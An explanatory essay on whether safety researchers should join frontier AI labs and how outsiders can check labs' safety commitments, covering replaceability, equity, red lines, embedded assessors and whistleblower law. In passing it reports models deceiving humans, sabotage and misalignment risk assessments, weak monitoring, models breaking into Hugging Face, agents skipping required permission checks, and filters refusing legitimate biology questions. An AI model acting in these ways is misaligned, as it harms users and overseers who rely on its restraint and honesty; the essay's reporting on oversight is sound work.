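Access matters less for some kinds of research. Before joining a lab's safety team, one researcher set out the arguments for and against doing so, and noted that most of the promising approaches to AI safety began elsewhere. One is AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its makers, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. A new employee will usually speed up a project that somebody else chose. Working at a lab does bring researchers closer to the systems that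 matter, and this counts for more if powerful AI is only a year or two away, because outside ideas would have little time to reach the labs.

The other attraction of joining is influence on a lab's practice. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams, gives a good example in *Principles for the AGI Race*. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included models able to do AI research entirely by themselves, but it did not specify whether the company would release such a model. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release models at the High or Critical level unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that promise.

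Employees won a real change to the lab's policy, but such a change can be fragile. The chief executive kept the final decision on whether a model was safe enough, and Saunders writes that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left.

A commenter on Rogero's essay argued that even a tiny improvement in the odds of safe superintelligence would justify joining a lab. If the labs have a 20% chance of building superintelligence that is safely aligned, the commenter argued, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. With 8 billion people alive, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth 800,000 lives on average. On this view, Rogero asks too much of a single researcher by expecting a substantial improvement.

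A critic replied that the same researcher might also shorten the time available to everyone else. Given enough time, nonprofit researchers might have far better odds than the labs, so losing some of it could outweigh what the newcomer gained.

As an illustration, suppose each extra month of preparation raises the odds of success by half a percentage point. Speeding up development by 0.02 of a month, or about 15 hours, would then cancel a benefit of a hundredth of a point.

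- An average employee at a lab of 5,000 people might speed up its work by one part in 5,000. Over two years that brings powerful AI forward by about 3.5 hours, which costs 0.0024 points. Joining is still good on balance.
- Someone who contributes ten times as much to progress brings it forward by 35 hours, which costs 0.024 points. The gain was 0.01, so joining now does harm.
- If the average employee's safety work adds only 0.001 points, the 3.5 hours already outweigh it.

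Speeding up one lab may speed up the whole field by less than this, and 80,000 Hours points out that delay also has drawbacks. If chips pile up in the meantime, progress could be more sudden later. Nobody knows any of these figures to within a factor of ten, and an error that large is enough to reverse the answer. The argument shows that a tiny chance of helping can justify taking a job, but the same reasoning applies to a tiny chance of doing harm.

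The commenter accepted that such numbers were possible but thought them unrealistic. The two eventually agreed on where they differed. The critic thought lab leaders were only pretending to work on alignment and would get in the way of anyone who took it seriously. The commenter thought that success would look like ordinary deep learning research, which the labs are good at. A person's view on this will probably settle whether they join well before they do the arithmetic.

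### What replaceability does to the sums

According to the replaceability argument, a person's effect in a job is the difference between what they do and what the person hired in their place would have done. People use it both to excuse harmful work, saying someone else would do it anyway, and to recommend safety work, saying the next candidate would care less.

80,000 Hours thinks "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak excuse. The lab offers the job to the person it expects to do the work best, so its second choice would probably do the harmful work less well. The labs' salaries also suggest that they are short of talent, in which case another willing applicant means more work gets done. Even if the work would happen regardless, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for not doing it oneself.

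Replaceability has to apply to the good a person does as well as the harm. Say a job produces 10 units of benefit and 5 of harm, and the next candidate would have produced 90% of each. The person who takes it adds 1 unit of benefit and 0.5 of harm. The net benefit shrinks from 5 units to 0.5 but is still positive, and a job that was harmful on balance would likewise stay harmful. Replaceability changes whether taking the job does more good than harm only if the two candidates would do it differently, for instance because only one would object to a bad launch. So applicants who rely on the argument should be able to say what they would do that the next person wouldn't.

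By late 2026, many safety organisations could not find the right people to grow as fast as they needed to, and serious money was waiting for good projects, according to Rodriguez in *It's still up to us in 2027*. This weakens one version of the argument for joining a lab, which assumed that safety work outside the labs was short of money, so a researcher who turned down a lab would either go unfunded or take a grant from someone else. A capable researcher who declines a lab's offer now is much less likely to displace anyone.

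### What 80,000 Hours advises

The charity's position on working at a frontier lab is "it's complicated". In its review, the charity favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, information security and designing safety policies. It recommends avoiding most others, including sales, fundraising and research that makes models more capable, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. It also warns that labs have suggested other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.

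80,000 Hours' advice in late 2026 is more urgent and is aimed more at people already working at the labs. According to its *Archive*, on 22 October its podcast host Rob Wiblin told lab staff to ask whether their project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or to stop it going badly, and to move immediately if it wasn't. Two weeks later, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he urged staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit. He thinks this works partly because many people at the labs want to do right, and partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys.

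Wiblin asked Anthropic's employees to keep pressing the company over a draft federal law it had privately circulated. By his account, the draft would let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary proved an imminent risk to a single court, and any order would lapse after 45 days. Anthropic had already agreed, after criticism online, to rewrite another part of the draft, on how far it would override state laws.

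At the end of November, Luisa Rodriguez reported that Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks most people should be influencing AI companies, influencing fast-moving policy or doing safety research that pays off quickly. Zabel thinks that for people already at a frontier lab, how they use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. Rodriguez adds that their voice will count only until AI can do their job. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* makes the same point about lab employees, and reports that OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments in response.

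Short timelines undermine a common plan to join a lab, rise over several years and use that influence when it matters. If the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, as Rodriguez fears, a recruit who needs a year to earn colleagues' trust has at most six months left to use it.

80,000 Hours is itself connected to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The charity discloses this connection, and Wiblin attacked Anthropic's bill despite it.

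### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith made the fullest public case for joining a lab while believing it might do terrible harm. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave.

His essay about the move makes many of the points a critic of Anthropic would make. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to hope that alignment proves easy, or else to rush to solve it using AI systems that people only partly trust. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify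 the risk. The only defence he accepts is that somebody else might build the technology anyway, and he would support a well-designed global agreement to prevent that.

Carlsmith separates three judgements that critics often run together. He thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to do what Anthropic is doing. But that doesn't mean Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its rivals say they would carry on regardless. Nor does it mean that nobody worried about safety should work there. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, since it can study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, but he is less sure of this than he would like.

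He doesn't treat that as decisive either. He writes that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one is harmful by default. A particular person's work can still have the opposite effect, and he believes this is true of several safety researchers he knows.

Carlsmith raises a good objection to his own job. Most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help with those. He still thinks the work is worth trying, and he also expected to learn how a lab operates after years of writing about the subject from outside.

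Some readers thought Carlsmith's own arguments should have led him to turn down the job. One said the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic yet reached the opposite conclusion, and accused him of rationalising a decision he knew to be wrong. The same reader thought he could do far more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the objections differently, which needn't be rationalisation.

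The essay is consistent, because someone can want a practice banned and still think the world is better with a careful person taking part until then. Its weak point is that Carlsmith's choice depended heavily on what else he could have done with his time, and he chose not to explain his thinking on that. He also writes that he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple it. Yet he hopes it would drop out of the race if necessary, which might harm it more than anything else would.

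### Putting views on record and keeping the freedom to write

Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined, so anyone can compare them with what he writes later. This is impossible for the great majority of lab employees. He refused to promise that his opinions would stay the same, which was reasonable because he might learn something that changed them.

A published record of a researcher's views can show that they changed, but not whether good arguments or friendly colleagues changed them. It could also fail because nobody checks it or because the researcher stops writing. The only evidence that it helps is anecdotal. Saunders wrote down his principles before reading Anthropic's position on SB 1047, the California AI bill, and was glad he had, because he could see clearly where the two conflicted.

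Carlsmith also negotiated over what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informed. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will count that as a strong reason to leave.

The approval rule covers the subject he will know most about. Confidentiality, lack of time and the wish to stay on good terms with colleagues can also keep a person quiet, even if nobody breaks the agreement. A right to publish is worth less if the lab can dismiss the person who uses it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. According to Wiblin, OpenAI gave each of them different reasons, all of them weak. OpenAI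 later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying what it was, and the Wall Street Journal has linked the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. Outsiders can't tell whether the three did anything wrong, but the dismissals may still discourage colleagues who were thinking of speaking up.

Saunders pointed out that under OpenAI's old exit agreements, the company could have fired a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then used that person's shares to stop them from speaking to the public or the government. Someone negotiating with a lab should therefore read the terms for leaving as carefully as the rules on publishing.

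### Money that survives leaving

80,000 Hours advises lab staff to stay ready to quit by keeping savings and intellectual influences outside the company. Carlsmith plans to arrange his spending so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost their value. Financial preparation is the easiest precaution to check, because a person can work out how many months they could live without a salary.

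Savings remove only the fear of hardship. An employee with three years of savings still has to give up millions in unvested shares to leave, and that sum grows with the company's success. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind without another job, so leaving on principle is possible for someone who can afford it. A few such cases can't show whether savings led people to leave, since people who save so that they can leave were probably already more willing to do so.

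Researchers can also go further and decline equity. One reader told Carlsmith that this was among the most basic precautions for anyone whose findings might imply that a model is unsafe. Carlsmith took the criticism seriously but decided to accept the shares for now. He cited the good he could do by donating, and acknowledged that he also cared about his own freedom and perhaps having children. He left open giving the shares up later.

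An Anthropic employee who holds equity said in the discussion that it hardly affected their decisions, and that they couldn't remember ever thinking about it when arguing for something costly to the company. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take this on trust, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider were much stronger sources of bias. If so, refusing equity would leave most of the bias in place.

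Refusing shares in the lab might weaken a researcher's case inside it. Someone who argues for a costly delay can be more persuasive if they stand to lose money too. Having no stake is probably better for persuading the public, because many people assume that a lab's warnings are advertising.

Carlsmith interpreted the reader's objection to his equity as a suggestion that labs pay safety staff the same amount entirely in cash. He is unsure which policy would be best. The main drawback of leaving the matter to individuals is that safety jobs would in effect pay far less than other jobs at the same lab, so some good researchers would choose the others. Paying the same amount in cash would avoid this. No frontier lab is publicly known to do this for its safety teams, so nobody knows how well it would work. But Anthropic already accepts the principle elsewhere, since the trustees who choose most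 of its directors have no financial stake in the company.

### Red lines written in advance

A red line is an event that a person has said beforehand would make them leave. At a house party, the blogger lovkush suggested to an Anthropic capabilities researcher that lab staff should publish their red lines. The researcher expected this to be a checkbox exercise, in which people would copy a standard statement with no consequences.

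A useful red line names an event that the researcher would actually hear about, such as the lab releasing a model after its own safety team had recorded that the required safeguards were not ready. "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is badly written because it never establishes a particular day on which the researcher has to leave. A red line should also set a deadline, and at least one person outside the company should have a copy.

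The main benefit of writing down a limit on the first day is that the researcher can compare later safeguards with the ones in place that day. Someone who accepts any change that leaves the safeguards at least 90% as strong as they were the day before can accept seven in a row and end up with safeguards less than half as strong as the original ones.

Karnofsky has explained why a company might be unable to write such a rule. Asked on a podcast when he would stop developing a model if he ran a lab, he said that clear signs of a powerful model trying to do harm would be enough. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act, so he couldn't name a test result in advance. This reasoning applies less to an individual employee, who can use a cruder rule because a mistaken resignation does much less damage than a lab's mistaken decision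 to stop.

Personal red lines can fail in the same way as company ones, because whoever wrote them can rewrite them. This is especially easy when nobody else has read them. No study appears to have compared lab staff who wrote red lines with staff who did not, and anecdotes may be skewed because people who kept theirs are more likely to mention it.

### Saunders's eight principles

Saunders looked to the Manhattan Project for guidance. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined it because he feared a German atomic bomb, and resigned once it was clear that Germany would not build one. Saunders wanted rules that would help a person do the same even when biased, misinformed or influenced by the people around them.

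His first two principles concern decisions that might cause a disaster. A company should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can, and should not impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of benefit. He suggests that the benefits might need to be ten times the costs, since a small miscalculation could erase a 10% margin. The next five are for anyone who acts because they think a rival would be worse. They should write down when they would stop racing, find out how close the rival is, compare the harm of the rival winning with the danger of the race itself, seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, and avoid giving power to people nobody can hold to account.

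The eighth principle, noticing when you can no longer uphold the others, is the one an ordinary employee can use directly. The warning signs include having information withheld, losing access to the people who decide, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. Saunders thinks the safest default is then to leave. He left OpenAI himself after concluding that its leaders were ignoring his proposals and that its governance had failed in the crisis over Altman.

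The signs are easy to misread, because most people in a company of several thousand don't know about important decisions, and a junior researcher may never have had access to lose. His own case is also weak evidence that principles keep people honest, because he began working them out during the argument over the Preparedness Framework and published them after he had resigned. They may have helped him understand a discomfort he already felt. Someone who adopted them before starting a job would test them harder.

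### A review every six months

After the researcher dismissed published red lines, lovkush proposed that people sign a short statement every six months saying they had thought about the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. People could copy that out too, but lovkush guessed that most would feel uncomfortable signing it without doing the thinking. The idea then became a private conversation twice a year with someone outside the company.

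The researcher worried that the conversation would feel like an inquisition. lovkush offered to hold it one to one, on the researcher's terms, and only to try to understand their views. The researcher started to ask how lovkush would feel about a similar talk every six months on the big things in life, but stopped halfway because both could see that it would be useful. Asked whether AI could cause human extinction within the next few decades, the researcher said, "Yes, of course." They parted without exchanging contact details, and lovkush doubted that the conversations would happen.

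An outsider can ask the questions that colleagues have stopped asking. But the employee chooses the outsider and may pick someone agreeable, and confidentiality rules may prevent the employee from sharing the most important facts. 80,000 Hours recommends a looser approach of staying in close touch with people who care about the same risks and making sure that some friends don't depend on the company for their income. The only support for either approach is that asking for another opinion is generally sensible.

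Six months is also a long time given how fast the labs are moving. If Rodriguez is right about the next 12 to 18 months, someone who starts now would have two or three of these conversations before it was too late to act on them. A researcher could instead agree to hold one within two weeks whenever something on their written list happens, and keep the half-yearly date for changes the list doesn't cover.

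## How to check whether a lab keeps its commitments

A researcher who has decided to resign if the lab breaks a particular promise needs to know when that happens. Labs rarely announce a breach. More often they revise the document containing the promise, or a deadline passes and nobody outside remembers it. Much of the checking is clerical work that anyone can do from public documents, but only people inside the lab can check some of the most important promises.

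### Keeping a record of promises

The first step is to save a dated copy of each commitment, because a company can change a web page without telling anyone. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, and acknowledged this only five months later. Anyone who had kept the 2023 policy could have found the deletion the same day with document-comparison software.

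Next, before the promise falls due, the record-keeper writes down what would count as a breach. This is easy to leave vague. One Anthropic employee lists a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy among the things that would make them quit. A critic asked what could count as such a violation if the February 2026 rewrite did not, and what the policy added to a general judgement of whether the leaders were trustworthy.

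The record also needs to name who could observe a breach. Anyone can see whether a report came out on time, but usually only staff, or an outsider with inside access, can see whether the company tested a model before its own engineers began using it. Each promise needs a due date too. If the company gave none, the record-keeper can check at regular intervals, perhaps every six months.

On that date, the record-keeper compares the current wording with the saved copy and marks the commitment as kept, broken, withdrawn before it fell due, or impossible to judge. Withdrawal is recorded separately because otherwise a company could keep a perfect record by deleting each promise shortly before it became inconvenient. The record-keeper also quotes the company's explanation beside the outcome, so that readers can notice when it repeats a reason, which may make that reason less convincing.

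Here is a completed row for one of Anthropic's promises.

| Entry | Regular Risk Reports |
|---|---|
| Saved text | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 24 February 2026: a report on the overall risk every three to six months |
| What would be a breach | No new report within six months of the last one |
| Who can observe it | Anyone |
| Due | 24 August 2026 |
| Changes since | From April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |
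| Outcome | Kept, ten days before the deadline |
| Company's explanation | None needed |
| Next due | 14 February 2027 |

The first Risk Report accompanied the new policy in February. The second followed 171 days later, on 14 August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In it, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But publishing on time required little sacrifice, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence of how the company behaves under pressure. The report also covered evidence only up to 15 July, a month before publication.

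Other parts of the policy are harder to check. Version 3.0 promised only to "work towards a practice of" outside review, so there is no date by which Anthropic would have broken the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time.

The policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which outsiders cannot measure. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its work. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had read her colleagues' report, thinks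 the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. For now an outsider would have to record "impossible to tell" and note that Cotra disagrees with the company.

It also matters which document the law can enforce. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for this purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls this framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Dario Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its Responsible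 Scaling Policy without violating the framework that California enforces. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### What outside scorekeepers have found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to score whether AI companies keep their promises. It turns the eight voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 into a detailed rubric, and scores 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

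A zero here means that the company had published no evidence, though its security might have been excellent or minimal. Wang and colleagues therefore measured disclosure more directly than conduct, and they recommend that companies publish how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. OpenAI's high score is compatible with its failure to give the Superalignment team the promised compute, because that promise was not one of the eight commitments.

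Other scorecards grade companies against what experts think they should do, regardless of what the companies promised. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, the best grade of any company. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, also put Anthropic first, with 35 out of 100. When the institute graded companies again in December 2025, OpenAI matched Anthropic's C+.

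The Future of Life Institute bases its index on companies' survey answers as well as public documents. In its survey responses (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. The graders could use this to identify the testers, but they had to rely largely on OpenAI to know how much the testers could see.

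An overall score can hide a serious failure. A lab that keeps 20 promises requiring little sacrifice and breaks one requiring a lot has kept 95% of its promises, even if the broken one was a promise to stop training a dangerous model. A record is more useful if it lists the promises that required a large sacrifice separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

Annual scorecards also go out of date quickly. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, built an online log called the AI Safety Watchtower to catch changes to companies' safety policies as they happen, including unannounced ones. The log is a good way to find deleted clauses, but it can't detect when a company ignores a clause that is still in its policy.

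The result of a check also depends on who chooses which actions to list. In the autumn of 2026 Calvin published nine recent actions by Anthropic that he thought contradicted its call for a slower pace, including $500 billion in computing deals and the end of its unconditional promise to pause. Amodei replied with his own list. He wrote that Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, and that it probably gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting. He added that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors cite them to promote their own models.

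Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine items better, and called four others ordinary business. Both lists seem broadly accurate, but each man chose his examples after the fact and few concern a dated promise, so neither list shows how often Anthropic keeps its promises. A record started in advance avoids this selection because nobody can leave out inconvenient entries later.

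A record kept this way still has gaps if it uses only public sources. Outsiders learned of the compute shortage at OpenAI because people who had been there talked to a journalist. At Google, even staff heard about the company's classified Pentagon contract informally.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times using material that the public cannot see. For a review published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or makers (METR, 2026). METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Anthropic allowed an outsider to disagree with it in public, which has some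 value regardless of the report's quality.

The most informative review, published on 20 October 2026, covered misalignment. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

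That reasoning can support the low rating only for a short time. If safety depends mostly on what models cannot do, it weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic may not notice when it is gone.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider using the published report would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, with no way of knowing it. This is only one case, but it involves the lab that scores best for openness.

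How much the public learns from an outside review depends largely on who controls publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote each lab a private report, and the labs then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. This arrangement let METR examine four companies at once, but a lab could keep the most damaging facts about itself private.

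### Assessors who work inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedded assessors with an employee's access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised OpenAI's assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later.

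| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Apollo: whether models work against their developers. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: what happens inside models during training |
| People and time | Six staff, with company laptops and desks | Apollo: six staff for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
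| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information. Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |
| Veto | None over METR's findings | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
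| Delay | None reported | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication |
| Payment | Anthropic's standard is that evaluators hold no equity and do not depend on the company financially | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better for checking promises. METR can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, has the narrowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control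 over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Even narrow redactions can remove important information. In its November study, METR examined how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, which is the kind of work METR's new access should make possible. In the public version, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow that acceleration. METR was free to tell readers that important findings were missing, so they can at least judge how much weight to give the rest.

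The assessors at OpenAI have agreed to investigate particular technical questions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes all four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an assessor's main function. He thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

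The rules also restrict conversations with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other.

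Altman's pledge can have its own row. The saved text is "employee-like access", and the assessors are best placed to observe a breach. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Altman set no date, so the entry for now is that OpenAI has not kept the promise but still could. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, which would be a sensible time to check again.

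EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was limiting the assignment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer. He said Apollo would get the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't yet judge the complaint. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

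A clean result from a narrow assessment is not very reassuring, though a newspaper might describe it in the same words as one from a broad assessment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. If a narrow assessment would find such a problem 30% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 23%. If a broad assessment would find it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

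Access is also of limited use without enough time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

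Both companies chose their own assessors and could decline to renew the arrangements. An assessor who wants to keep the best access in the industry therefore has a reason to avoid a dispute over a borderline finding. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have the right, in some form, to publish the terms of their arrangements. This reduces the problem because a lab that cuts off an assessor or withholds documents will probably have to explain itself. The right to publish is the most valuable clause in the OpenAI agreements because, without it, outsiders would not know how far those agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

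### What employees can report, and to whom

An assessor with limited access may depend on employees to tell them where to look. Until recently, American law gave those employees little protection, because most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worry people at the labs come from conduct that is legal.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 staff letter whose signatories included William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. It also asked them to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to support a culture in which staff could voice concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Its boldest request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who made confidential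 information about risks public after other channels had failed.

SB 53 protects only those California employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

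SB 53 protects an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities, sees the company ignore its published framework, and reports this to the attorney general. Someone in Jacob Coxon's old job might not qualify. The law does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. It covers only employees, so embedded assessors probably have to rely on their contracts.

Two older federal laws also help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer for the sole purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public in November 2026, and it could matter if the company misled investors about its safeguards. OpenAI's staff will not have it until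 their company lists.

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish. The EU's general protections against retaliation were due to cover such reports from 2 August 2026. These protections mainly help people with a working relationship in the EU, so a researcher in San Francisco could use the channel but might get little protection.

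A pending federal bill would fill more of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report an AI-related danger or security weakness even when the company has broken no law, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

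Company policies cover more people, but each company enforces its own. Since October 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for staff to report breaches anonymously, and the company promised then not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that same month, only after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its index to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

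How employees expect their managers to react probably matters more than the wording. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi thinks the dismissals could make colleagues more careful around outside assessors.

Someone who suspects a breach should therefore speak to a lawyer before copying documents or approaching an assessor. Protection depends on who they are, what they believe and whom they tell, and they could lose it by getting any of these wrong.

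### Safety claims under consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive their customers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

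Under the FTC's legal test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect what they buy or do. If a lab tells customers that its agent always asks before using an outside tool, but internal tests show that it often doesn't, the claim is specific and false. It also matters to anyone who has given the agent access to their email, so the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case.

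This test is much harder to apply to a promise to pause training. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training a later model. The promise is also about the future, so the FTC would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep it, or kept advertising it after deciding to break it. A company that rewrites its policy openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has given customers accurate notice of the change.

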